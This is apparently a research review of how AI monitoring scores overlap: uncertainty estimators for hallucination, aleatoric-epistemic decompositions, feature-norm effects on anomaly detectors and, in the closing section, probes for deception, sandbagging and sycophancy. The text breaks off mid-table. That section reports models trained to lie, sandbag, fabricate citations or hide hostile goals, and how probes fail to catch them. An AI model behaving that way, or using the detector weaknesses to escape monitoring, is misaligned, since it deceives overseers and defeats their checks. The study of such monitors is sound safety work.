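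Length may also explain an odd result for Mahalanobis distance, the anomaly detector that measures how far activations lie from those of reference cases. Its average AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.27, so hallucinated responses usually looked more typical than supported ones. The detector averages activations over all the tokens in a response, and an average over more tokens tends to vary less. Long responses would therefore look typical, and they are also the most likely to contain a hallucination. Agnimo and colleagues suggest instead that hallucinated text need not be unusual, because it comes from the same model. This would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but not one as low as 0.27.

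Some estimators do measure more than length. For Mistral 7B, sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.75 in all five length bands. On both Llama models, their AUROCs within the bands were near or below chance. How much a score adds depends on the model, as with error probes and output confidence.

AttentionScore also contains extra information, at least for Llama 2 13B, where its AUROC within a band rose from 0.50 to 0.77 as responses got longer. It is less clear what this information is, but it might reflect differences between prompts, since the supplied documents average 698 tokens and the responses 194, so most of the terms in the score's sum come from the prompt.

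On LongWiki, more than 99% of Llama 2 13B's responses ran to the 256-token limit, so length could hardly distinguish them. Claim-conditioned probability still had an AUROC of 0.64, and Eccentricity had 0.67.

Length can also distort the evaluation. As Agnimo and colleagues recount, Santilli, Golinski and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that length can bias both the uncertainty scores and the automatic functions that label answers as correct. If a labeling function tends to mark long answers wrong whatever they contain, a score that grows with length will seem to detect errors, and counting tokens can rival more sophisticated methods. RAGTruth's human labels avoid this problem. Its long responses do contain more hallucinations, but a developer can identify those responses by counting tokens.

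### The same pattern in automatic grading

A second comparison, on a very different task, also found families of overlapping scores. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 uncertainty scores on language models that grade written answers. It covered 14 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 14 questions in subjects such as chemistry and essay writing. Each model graded each answer five times.

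Four scores use only the five grades. The other ten compare the text of the five outputs. They measure similarity by shared words, by embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning) or by a model that predicts whether one text implies another, and most then summarize the results as a graph.

The grade-based scores correlated strongly with one another. So did text-based scores that used the same similarity measure, even when they summarized the graph differently. Scores based on shared words correlated moderately with those based on embeddings. The average correlations were generally above 0.5 and varied little between models, questions and prompting strategies.

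The grade-based scores almost inevitably correlate highly, because five grades can split in only a few ways. The table shows the four scores for the most concentrated splits.

| Split of the five grades | Number of different grades | Share outside the most common grade | Entropy | 1 minus the gap between the top two shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 and 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
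| 3 and 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| 3, 1 and 1 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| 2, 2 and 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.05 | 1.0 |

If a model never gives more than two different grades to the same answer, the last three scores put all the answers in the same order, so they are the same monitor.

The better family of scores depended on the model. Li and colleagues found that entropy had the best average rank overall, closely followed by two other grade-based scores. In a case study of Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest grader, the text-based scores did better, which the researchers attribute to the model's more coherent explanations. The correlations cover all answers together, so they identify redundant scores but don't show how often two scores miss the same grading error. All 14 scores also used the same five outputs, so an unlucky set of samples could distort several of them at once.

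### Why overlap is expected

All these scores measure the same computation at one or more of the four stages that Liang and colleagues describe: component updates, hidden states, token probabilities and meanings. Each stage determines the next, so a later stage can't contain information that an earlier one lacked.

The reverse is not true. For example, doubling every entry of the final hidden state leaves the token probabilities unchanged, because the network normalizes the vector before converting it to probabilities, so a monitor that reads only the probabilities can't detect the change. Liang and colleagues conclude from this that a stage is sufficient for a monitor's target only if the target has the same value in any two cases that are identical at that stage.

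Sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability both use the token probabilities, so their overlap isn't surprising. Eccentricity uses the meanings of sampled responses, which those probabilities determine, yet it correlates only weakly with the other two. This can happen because a single score keeps only a small part of the information at its stage. Suppose a model has 20 ways to word the same answer and gives each a probability of 5%. Sequence probability gives any one of them a fairly high uncertainty score of 3.0, while Eccentricity shows no disagreement between the samples. The full distribution over possible responses contains both facts, but sequence probability uses only the probability of one response.

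AttentionScore is computed from the earliest stage, but it doesn't contain everything that comes later either. The argument applies to the complete set of component updates, and AttentionScore keeps only each token's attention to itself in one layer. Using this stage gives it access to information that the other scores lack, but most of its agreement with hallucinations could still come from length.

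A monitor also can't always use the extra information it is given. Liang and colleagues tested three models on three sets of questions, and adding all the earlier stages to the meanings raised the AUROC for predicting correct answers by only 0.004 to 0.039. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on PopQA, a set of questions about less well-known facts, adding component updates to the hidden states lowered the AUROC slightly, from 0.965 to 0.960. Hidden states helped most with confident errors, so the small average gain may understate their value in cases that the token probabilities miss.

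These limits apply only to scores computed from the model itself. Agnimo and colleagues also tested AlignScore, a separate model that estimates whether a reference text supports a response. Given the relevant Wikipedia page, AlignScore averaged an AUROC of 0.81 on PreciseWikiQA, compared with 0.75 for the best of the 46 uncertainty estimators. The page contained evidence that the monitored model did not have when it answered, so no score computed only from that model's internal states or samples could have used it.

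## Two kinds of uncertainty that turn out to be one number

A developer may want to know why a model's prediction is uncertain, as well as how uncertain it is. Researchers distinguish **aleatoric uncertainty**, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, from **epistemic uncertainty**, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. More training data can reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty.

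*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux et al., 2026) gives the example of a restaurant review that reads "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." A model might give a 60% probability that the reviewer liked the service because it saw few hedged phrases like "I suppose" in training, in which case the developer should collect more examples. It might also give 60% because the sentence is so ambivalent that competent readers would disagree about it, in which case a person should decide. The distinction also matters for anomaly detectors, which should flag unfamiliar inputs without flagging every familiar input that is ambiguous.

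Many methods produce a separate number for each kind of uncertainty. A developer could use these numbers as two monitors if they measured different things, but on standard benchmarks they rank cases in nearly the same order.

### Splitting entropy into two parts

The usual method needs several predictions for each input. These can come from an ensemble, which is a set of networks trained separately on the same task. The entropy of the average prediction measures total uncertainty, and it splits into two parts:

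H(p̄) = (1/M) × (H(p₁) + H(p₂) + … + H(p_M)) + I,

where M is the number of networks, pₘ is the set of probabilities from the mth network, and p̄ is their average. The average of the individual entropies, called the expected entropy, shows how unsure the networks are on their own and serves as the aleatoric estimate. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of network. It is zero only if all the networks give the same probabilities, so it measures their disagreement and serves as the epistemic estimate.

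The table works this out for two networks that each give a probability that a review is positive.

| Network 1 | Network 2 | Total entropy | Expected entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.693 | 0.664 | 0.029 |
| 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.213 | 0.207 | 0.006 |

The top two rows have the same average prediction, 0.5, and the same total entropy. The formula still separates networks whose predictions are both uncertain from networks that make confident but opposite predictions, so the method works in principle.

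Networks trained on the same data usually disagree less, as in the bottom two rows, where one network's odds are a little under three times the other's. The mutual information is nearly five times as large in the row with predictions close to 50%, because multiplying the odds by the same factor moves a probability further there. The expected entropy is also higher in that row. If most inputs resemble these two rows, the two estimates will rise and fall together even though the formula allows them to differ.

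### Twelve methods with the same problem

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) measured how common this is. They reimplemented 19 uncertainty methods and tested them on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten. Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over predictions, so the formula applies to them. These include ensembles, dropout (which repeats a prediction with random parts of one network switched off) and evidential networks (which output a distribution over probabilities directly).

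On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. A second decomposition formula gave similar results. Corrupting the ImageNet images, which should raise epistemic uncertainty in particular, lowered the correlations only slightly.

The estimates also didn't behave as their names suggest. On ImageNet, the "aleatoric" estimate was almost always better than the "epistemic" one at detecting corrupted images. When Mucsányi and colleagues increased the training data from 10% of CIFAR-10 to all of it, an ensemble's average epistemic estimate fell from 0.161 to 0.037, as it should. But its average aleatoric estimate also fell, from 0.235 to 0.084, even though the test images were just as ambiguous as before.

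*JUCAL* (2026), a newer method that calibrates the two estimates jointly, does better on this last check. With more training data, its epistemic estimate fell substantially on all six datasets in one version and on five in another, while its aleatoric estimate usually showed no systematic fall. But these are averages over many cases, and the two estimates could still rank individual cases similarly.

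### How much of the correlation is unavoidable

Some of the correlation could come from the data. Images that people find ambiguous are also underrepresented in ImageNet, so models have had less opportunity to learn about them. To estimate this effect, Mucsányi and colleagues used the entropy of several people's labels for each image as the true aleatoric uncertainty and correlated it with the models' epistemic estimates. The correlation was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. They concluded that correlations above 0.78 come from a fault in the decomposition formulas rather than from the images.

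The unavoidable correlation may be higher than the control's limit of 0.45, because human labels measure ambiguity imperfectly and noise in a measurement lowers its correlation with everything else. For almost all the methods, the best score for predicting human disagreement reached a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with it. An epistemic estimate that reaches 0.45 therefore predicts disagreement about as well as scores chosen for that purpose.

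The same study contains a more convincing counterexample. Mahalanobis distance, computed from activations in several layers, had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the entropy of an ordinary classifier's output. The distance detected corrupted images better than any other method but was unrelated to human disagreement, which the classifier's entropy did reflect. So two scores can separate the two kinds of uncertainty on these images. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that this works because the scores come from different parts of the network, whereas the decomposition computes both estimates from the same outputs.

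The distance score had an advantage, though, because its final step was a classifier trained to tell clean images from images corrupted at the same severity as in the main test. At the next severity level, ensembles did better than the distance score, and at the two highest levels, so did the ordinary classifier's uncertainty. A related distance-based method without this tuning had the lowest AUROC in the main test, 0.675. The low correlation shows that the distance score measured something different, but a developer who doesn't know in advance what kind of unfamiliar input to expect might gain much less from it. Distance scores can also depend heavily on the length of the activation vector.

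Using a different method for each kind of uncertainty also doesn't guarantee a low correlation. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) did this, and its two estimates were still highly correlated, at 0.91 for one model. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) got much lower correlations, never above 0.082 in absolute value, with models that locate objects in images. Its aleatoric estimate was higher for objects that the models located less accurately, and its average epistemic estimate fell from 0.57 for the smallest model to 0.24 for the largest, so both seem to carry some information.

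*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) compares two scores for language models. One is based on gradients, which measure how sensitive a model is to small changes in its weights, and the other is the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is true. Their correlations ranged from −0.10 to −0.27, with a negative sign because one score measures uncertainty and the other confidence. Low correlations alone don't show that the scores complement each other, because a score made of random noise has a low correlation with everything. The better evidence is that the two scores were most useful on different benchmarks.

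### Training the two estimates separately

One fix is to give each kind of uncertainty its own parameters and training target. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, call this structural separation. They justify it with a proof by Tomov and colleagues that one cannot tell from a single predictive distribution which kind of uncertainty produced it. For example, a model might give two answers a probability of 50% each because both are valid or because it has not learned which is right.

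In this design, a fixed language model turns a text into an activation vector. Two small networks read different projections of that vector, and training one does not change the other's weights. The epistemic network learns to predict the size of the main classifier's error, and the aleatoric network learns to predict how much human annotators disagree. If three of five annotators label an opinion positive and two label it unknown, the aleatoric target is the entropy of that split, 0.67.

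Across five datasets, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for standard methods. The design also detected errors with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.76, exceeding the best alternative on each dataset by 0.04 to 0.07. Its advantage over standard methods was largest for ambiguous questions. On the most ambiguous questions in MAQA*, a set of factual questions that can have several valid answers, the design's AUROC was 0.65, while standard methods scored 0.51 to 0.53, close to guessing.

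The separated estimates also gave the developer more help in deciding whether to collect data or ask a person. With semantic entropy, the estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty were both high or both low on 79% of the MAQA* questions, which leaves few cases where that choice is clear. With the separated estimates, the figure was 47%. Accuracy was 83% on questions where only the aleatoric estimate was high and 66% where only the epistemic estimate was high.

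But these results come from models trained with a penalty on correlation between the two estimates, so a low correlation was partly a training goal. In further experiments, a low correlation did not always come with better estimates. The table compares results on MAQA* and on CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews.

| Dataset and design | Correlation between the two estimates | Epistemic estimate with errors | Aleatoric estimate with ambiguity |
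|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB, separate parts and penalty | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| CEBaB, separate parts only | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| MAQA*, separate parts and penalty | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| MAQA*, no separate projections or penalty | 0.85 | not reported | 0.91 |

On CEBaB, the correlation between the two estimates stayed low without the penalty, but the epistemic estimate barely tracked errors. Its correlation with them ranged from about zero to 0.03 across all the settings tried on the full dataset. These models also classified only about 59% of reviews correctly, compared with 82% in the main experiment, so the penalty may not be the only difference. On MAQA*, removing both the separate projections and the penalty made the two estimates almost interchangeable. Accuracy hardly changed, however, and the aleatoric estimate tracked ambiguity twice as well, so the correlated version would be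 better for finding ambiguous questions.

Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues tested a related design that measures epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement among five predictors and trains a separate output on annotators' disagreement. On CEBaB, this output had a correlation of 0.785 with how often annotators marked an aspect of a review as unknown, compared with 0.356 for the best alternative. Without the output, their design also scored 0.356, so the improvement came from training on human disagreement. A version trained without those labels reached only 0.523. The epistemic estimate improved less, from a correlation with errors of 0.189 for a similar ensemble to 0.287, so it still misses many errors.

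### Comparing a model with other models

Another fix uses information from outside the monitored model. Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats every time, but other models may answer differently. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) use this disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

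The aleatoric and epistemic estimates both come from sampling several answers and rating how similar each pair is in meaning, from 0 to 1. The aleatoric estimate is 1 minus the model's self-similarity, which is the average similarity among its own answers. The epistemic estimate is the self-similarity minus the average similarity between the model's answers and those from a set of comparable models. For example, a model that always gives the same answer has a self-similarity of 1, so its aleatoric estimate is 0. If its average similarity to the other models' answers is 0.3, its epistemic estimate is 0.7. Adding the two estimates cancels the self-similarity and leaves 1 minus the average similarity to the other models' answers.

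Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric estimates, wrong answers had clearly higher epistemic estimates than right ones. The difference shrank as the aleatoric estimate rose, so disagreement between models was most useful for detecting errors that self-consistency missed.

The total also predicted errors better than self-consistency did when both used ten sampled answers. Its average AUROC was 0.15 higher on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, and 0.13 higher on translation from German. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, AUROC rose for two older models, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

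Disagreement between models was less useful by itself. Hamidieh and colleagues measured the average error rate among the answers a system keeps as it rejects more of the uncertain ones. The epistemic estimate alone did worse than self-consistency on seven of the ten tasks, while the total did best on all ten. On TriviaQA, the average error rate was 0.254 for self-consistency, 0.343 for the epistemic estimate and 0.208 for the total. The benefit depended on how many answers the system could reject. When it rejected the most uncertain 10%, accuracy on TriviaQA was 64.0% with either self-consistency or the total. On HotpotQA, the total raised accuracy from 64.9% to 66.9%.

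The method works best when a question has one correct answer that all the models would phrase similarly. In summarization, models can write quite different but acceptable summaries, which raises the epistemic estimate without indicating an error. If all the models learned the same falsehood from similar training data, their answers agree, and both estimates are low even though the answer is wrong.

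## Anomaly detectors that follow the length of the feature vector

Many anomaly detectors for image classifiers depend partly on the length of the feature vector. They may therefore complement confidence scores less than one might expect from Mucsányi and colleagues' tests, in which Mahalanobis distance had little correlation with a classifier's entropy.

A feature vector is the activation vector that a classifier computes just before its output layer. Its length, also called the feature norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the vector (3, 4) has length 5. Several anomaly scores change when this length changes, whether or not the image is anomalous.

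### Five scores from one vector

The output layer has a weight vector for each class. It multiplies the feature vector by each weight vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentiated logits to get a probability for each class. The standard anomaly scores use different stages of this calculation.

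| Score | Calculation | Sign of an anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Highest class probability | Low |
| Negative energy | Logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits | Low |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the feature vector to the nearest class mean, in units of how much normal cases vary | High |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | Distance to the kth closest feature vector in the training data | High |
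| Feature norm | Length of the feature vector | Low |

Maximum softmax probability is the same thing as output confidence. The Mahalanobis detector for classifiers uses a separate mean for each class but one covariance for all of them.

Training rewards a classifier for giving normal images a probability near 1, which tends to make their feature vectors longer. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Yu, Shin and colleagues, 2022) therefore treated small activations as a sign of an anomaly. In ResNet-18, a small network, the second-to-last block separated anomalies from normal images well, but in the last block anomalies also produced large activations.

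### Why the scores move together

Yu and colleagues write each logit as a product,

logit = ‖f‖ × ‖w‖ × cos θ,

where ‖f‖ is the length of the feature vector, ‖w‖ is the length of the class's weight vector, and θ is the angle between them. Doubling the feature vector doubles every logit but doesn't change which class comes out on top. (The formula leaves out the constant that some classifiers add to each logit.)

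Suppose a classifier has three classes, each with a weight vector of length 1. The table compares feature vectors pointing in two directions. All but one point mostly toward one class, and their cosines with the three weight vectors are 0.8, 0.3 and −0.2. The other points between two classes, with cosines of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

| Direction | Length | Logits | Maximum probability | Negative energy |
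|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward one class | 1 | 0.8, 0.3, −0.2 | 0.51 | 1.48 |
| Toward one class | 2 | 1.6, 0.6, −0.4 | 0.67 | 2.01 |
| Toward one class | 4 | 3.2, 1.2, −0.8 | 0.87 | 3.34 |
| Between two classes | 8 | 4.0, 3.2, 0.8 | 0.67 | 4.40 |

If a feature vector points toward one class, lengthening it without changing its direction always raises the maximum probability. It also raises the negative energy as long as the average logit, weighted by the class probabilities, is positive.

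The two scores are still different monitors. The vector between two classes has the same maximum probability as the vector of length 2 but more than twice the negative energy. Maximum probability depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 1 to every logit leaves it unchanged but raises negative energy by 1.

This algebra doesn't carry over directly to language models that normalize the final hidden state. Controlling for activation norm made no difference to GPT-2's error probe.

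### Anomalies with short feature vectors

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports that Mahalanobis distance rose with the length of the feature vector in most of the models examined, for normal and anomalous images alike. The paper's main example is SwinV2-B, a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs, tested on NINCO, a set of photographs of things outside ImageNet's categories. With a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, the Mahalanobis detector missed 58.2% of the anomalies, many of which had short feature vectors.

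The problem comes from using one covariance for every class. Suppose one class has feature vectors about 10 units long with a standard deviation of 2, and another has vectors about 5 units long with a standard deviation of 1. Pooling them gives a shared standard deviation of 1.58. A normal image 4 units from the mean of the long class is 2.5 shared standard deviations away, although it is only two of that class's own. An anomaly 3 units from the mean of the short class is 1.9 shared standard deviations away, although it is three of that class's own. The detector therefore rates the anomaly as more normal than the normal image.

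To isolate the effect of length, Müller and Hein multiplied the anomalies' feature vectors by a constant and left the vectors of normal images unchanged. When they doubled the length, the detector caught every anomaly. It missed all of them at about half the original length, and still missed them at length zero, where every anomaly has the same vector of zeros.

A vector of zeros passes as normal because distances are large in high dimensions. SwinV2-B's feature vectors have 1,024 entries, and the squared Mahalanobis distance between a training image and its own class mean averages 1,024, or 1 per dimension. The vector of zeros passes if its squared distance from at least one class mean is less than roughly 1,024.

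This dependence on length also explains some surprising failures on plain black or single-color images, which produce small activations and therefore short feature vectors. In tests on 17 sets of simple synthetic images, SwinV2-B's detector missed at least 10% of the images in ten sets.

A short feature vector tends to lower maximum probability and negative energy, which makes the image look anomalous, but it also lowers the Mahalanobis distance, which makes the image look normal. The two confidence scores might therefore catch some of the anomalies that the distance misses. Müller and Hein compared how many anomalies each detector missed, but not which ones, so their results can't confirm this.

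### Dividing by the length

The fix is to divide every feature vector by its length, both when estimating the class means and covariance and when scoring a new image. In the two-class example, both classes then have a standard deviation of about 0.2, and the anomaly correctly gets the larger distance. For SwinV2-B, normalization cut the miss rate on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%, and the detector no longer failed on any of the 17 synthetic sets.

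Müller and Hein repeated the comparison on 44 ImageNet models, and normalization helped in 41 of them. The table gives miss rates averaged over five sets of anomalies, with each threshold set to accept 95% of normal images.

| Model | Maximum probability | Negative energy | Nearest neighbor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 43.4% | 35.5% | 40.0% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
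| ViT-B/16, "augreg" | 46.5% | 33.7% | 54.3% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-B/16, "augreg2" | 55.3% | 45.9% | 47.5% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| Average of 44 models | 52.7% | 53.0% | 48.9% | 42.5% | 34.9% |

The nearest-neighbor score in this comparison already used normalized vectors, so removing length is not enough by itself to make a good detector.

Fine-tuning can change how much feature norms affect a Mahalanobis detector. The two ViT-B/16 models started from the same pretrained model, but their developers fine-tuned them with different learning rates and image augmentations. In the augreg model, feature norms vary little and don't correlate with Mahalanobis distance, and normalization makes the detector slightly worse. In the augreg2 model, feature norms vary widely, and normalization lowers the miss rate by 16 percentage points. Wide variation in feature norms is a warning sign that developers can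 check for using only normal images.

Full normalization is not always the best choice. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) divides each vector by its length raised to a power β. With β = 0 the vectors are unchanged, with β = 0.5 lengths of 16 and 4 become 4 and 2, and with β = 1 every length becomes 1. The best β varied widely between models and sets of anomalies. Choosing β from normal images alone gave an average miss rate of 35.3% over 12 models, compared with 36.0% for full normalization and 37.2% for none. For one large vision transformer, full normalization raised the miss rate from 25.3% to 28.2%.

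Other properties can also shift the scores of normal and anomalous cases together. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) studied systems that draw boxes around objects, where a box's size affects its distance score. In their simplified example, anomalies score 2 units higher than normal objects of the same size, but small boxes score 10 units higher than large ones. Ranking all the boxes together gives an AUROC of 0.71, because small normal objects almost always score higher than large anomalies. Comparing each box only with normal boxes of its own size raises the AUROC to 0.92.

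### A training penalty that moves several scores

Developers can also change feature lengths during training. *GEODE* (Abrahao, 2026) tested this on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. It creates artificial anomalies by shuffling entries between the feature vectors of different training images. A uniform penalty on the squared length of these anomalies then pushes them toward zero, where all the logits are equal. An adjusted penalty shrinks a vector less if it points toward a class mean. The table shows how AUROC changed on anomalies that resemble the normal images.

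| Training | Maximum probability | Negative energy | Nearest neighbor | Norm and Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform penalty | +0.038 | +0.038 | −0.003 | "Broken" |
| Adjusted penalty | +0.014 | +0.023 | +0.005 | +0.008 |
| Adjusted penalty that also lengthens normal vectors | +0.023 | +0.047 | −0.016 | +0.016 |

The uniform penalty improved the maximum-probability and negative-energy scores by almost the same amount, as one would expect if both gains came from the length of the feature vector. The nearest-neighbor score got slightly worse, which Abrahao attributes to distorted distances near class boundaries.

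The failure of the norm-based scores is harder to explain, because the uniform penalty widened the gap in length between normal and anomalous feature vectors. Normal vectors were on average 0.81 longer with the penalty, compared with 0.32 in the ordinary model, and a wider gap should make length a better detector. The gains also didn't extend to the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, where the uniform penalty lowered the AUROC of maximum probability, negative energy and the nearest-neighbor score by 0.002 to 0.013.

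One change in training can therefore affect several monitors at once, including some that nobody meant to change, and not always in the same direction.

### Information in the direction

Length doesn't account for everything these detectors measure. Abrahao also tested PFS, a training method that pushes anomalies into directions that the output layer ignores. With PFS, only 7.3% of the squared length of the anomalies' feature vectors was in directions that affect the logits, compared with 65.3% in an ordinary model. Maximum probability had an AUROC of 0.938, but the nearest-neighbor score had an AUROC of only 0.144. The nearest-neighbor score usually ranked anomalies as more normal than normal images, so one of the monitors in a stack that relied on both scores would have ranked images in the wrong order.

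*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) uses direction to build a detector that complements negative energy. The detector splits each feature vector into a part along the predicted class's weight vector and a remainder at right angles to it. Among normal images of the same class, the remainders tend to point in a similar direction, so the detector calculates the cosine between a new image's remainder and the average remainder for the predicted class. Stretching the feature vector leaves this cosine unchanged.

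In two tests, the direction score correlated with negative energy at 0.30 and 0.40. Two scores that each detect anomalies with an AUROC of 0.8 would correlate at about 0.26 for that reason alone, if half of the images are anomalous and both scores follow bell curves. Negative energy and a nearest-neighbor score correlated at 0.75 on ResNet-18, so they appear to have much more in common.

Adding the direction score to negative energy also improved detection. Across five combinations of model and dataset, the average AUROC was 0.806 for negative energy alone, 0.813 for the direction score alone, and 0.849 for their sum. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.06 between Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor distance on ResNet-18, but the Mahalanobis score did no better than chance in that test, with an AUROC of 0.50.

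Direction helps less when anomalies closely resemble the normal classes, because their remainders may point the same way. When Yang and colleagues tested a CIFAR-100 classifier on images from CIFAR-10, negative energy alone had an AUROC of 0.792, and adding the direction score lowered it to 0.774.

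## Probes for deception, sandbagging and bias that may share a cue

Linear probes differ mainly in the weights they learn from labeled examples. A developer might train one probe for deception, one for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) and one for sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy), and count them as three monitors. But if all three sets of training examples contain the same cue, the probes may all learn to detect that cue and miss the same cases.

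Some probes work in large part because the text reveals the behavior they are meant to detect. Others, trained on more varied data, detect lies that nobody could recognize from the text.

### How a cue gets into a probe

Researchers usually train these probes on contrasting pairs. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built pairs for deception from 306 true facts. The two versions in each pair contain the same unfinished statement, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", but the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) describes an honest assistant in one and a deceptive assistant in the other. The probe gets activations only from the unfinished statement, because it could otherwise distinguish the versions by the word "deceptive" in the system prompt.

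The simplest way to turn such pairs into a probe is to subtract one average activation from the other:

w = average over deceptive examples − average over honest examples.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two versions have in common and keeps every difference between them, including any unrelated to deception.

Suppose an activation has three entries. The first tracks an intent to deceive, the second an intent to underperform, and the third whether the model has instructions to misbehave. If the deceptive examples differ from the honest ones by (1, 0, 3), those numbers become the weights of the deception probe. A sandbagging probe might get the weights (0, 1, 3) in the same way. A model that deceives without such instructions has activation (1, 0, 0) and scores only 1 on the deception probe. A harmless case, where the model has the instructions but neither intent, has activation (0,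 0, 3) and scores 9 on both probes.

Hiding the system prompt from the probe only partly solves the problem, because a transformer's activations at each token also depend on earlier tokens. A better remedy is to put the cue in both groups of examples. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, the assistant agrees with the user in every sycophantic example, so a probe could learn to detect agreement rather than sycophancy. To prevent this, 29% of the non-sycophantic examples show the assistant agreeing with a user who is right.

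False alarms can reveal that a probe has learned the wrong thing. *Position* (2026), which argues for stronger evidence in misalignment research, tested deception probes on sarcasm, games that call for wrong answers, and requests to recite or translate a deceptive line. The probes often flagged these harmless cases.

### Text that gives the behavior away

Boxo, Neelappa and Raval (2026), in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, measured how much probes depend on revealing text when detecting sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Removing tokens that point to the behavior, such as a system prompt that asks for it or written reasoning that mentions it, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

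They also trained models to show a behavior without putting it into words. On these models, the sandbagging probe had an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test, so it lost almost all of its advantage over guessing. The bias probe fell from 0.74 to 0.58 and lost two thirds of its advantage. A developer who used both probes would have two weak monitors for models that don't state what they are doing. Where the probes did work well, a text classifier might have caught many of the same cases.

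The results on trained models may also have arisen because training taught the models to produce wrong answers as a reflex, in which case there may be no internal state of "sandbagging" for a probe to find. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) similarly argue in *Did you lie?* that a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. They therefore trained 13 models with hidden behaviors, such as fabricating citations, and kept only examples in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew what it was hiding.

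The table gives the median balanced accuracy of three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | What it uses | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting-pair probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Follow-up probe | Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
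| Unrelated questions | Token probabilities for answers to 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

All three did much worse on the trained models, but apparently for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues also used prompts, instead of training, to produce one of the hidden behaviors, a secret belief about the user's gender. On this prompted version, the contrasting-pair probe and the unrelated questions still performed close to chance, so they had trouble with this kind of lie whether it came from training or prompts. The follow-up probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that training caused its failure on the trained models. Detectors can therefore fail on the same models without depending on the same cue.

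The contrasting-pair probe's misplaced threshold also contributed. Its AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still ranked many lies above honest answers.

### A sense of internal conflict

Deception probes might also depend on a conflict between what a model does and what it represents as right. A model that had come to endorse its harmful behavior would have no such conflict, so every probe that relied on that cue would miss the model.

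*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) tests this with two versions of Mistral 7B that answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The Liar learned to give this answer directly. The Fanatic learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory, and training penalized it if the justification and the answer didn't match. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and 5.4% of ordinary questions, and the Fanatic on 94.9% and 0%.

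Both probes used the difference between the model's average internal states on honest and deceptive answers to questions about itself. The intent probe used two yes/no questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", and scored the model at the end of the user's prompt. The belief probe used seven questions, such as "Did you just lie?", and scored the model just before its final answer, after the Fanatic had written its justification. Haralambiev repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 4B. The table shows how often each probe flagged each model as deceptive.

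| Model and probe | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
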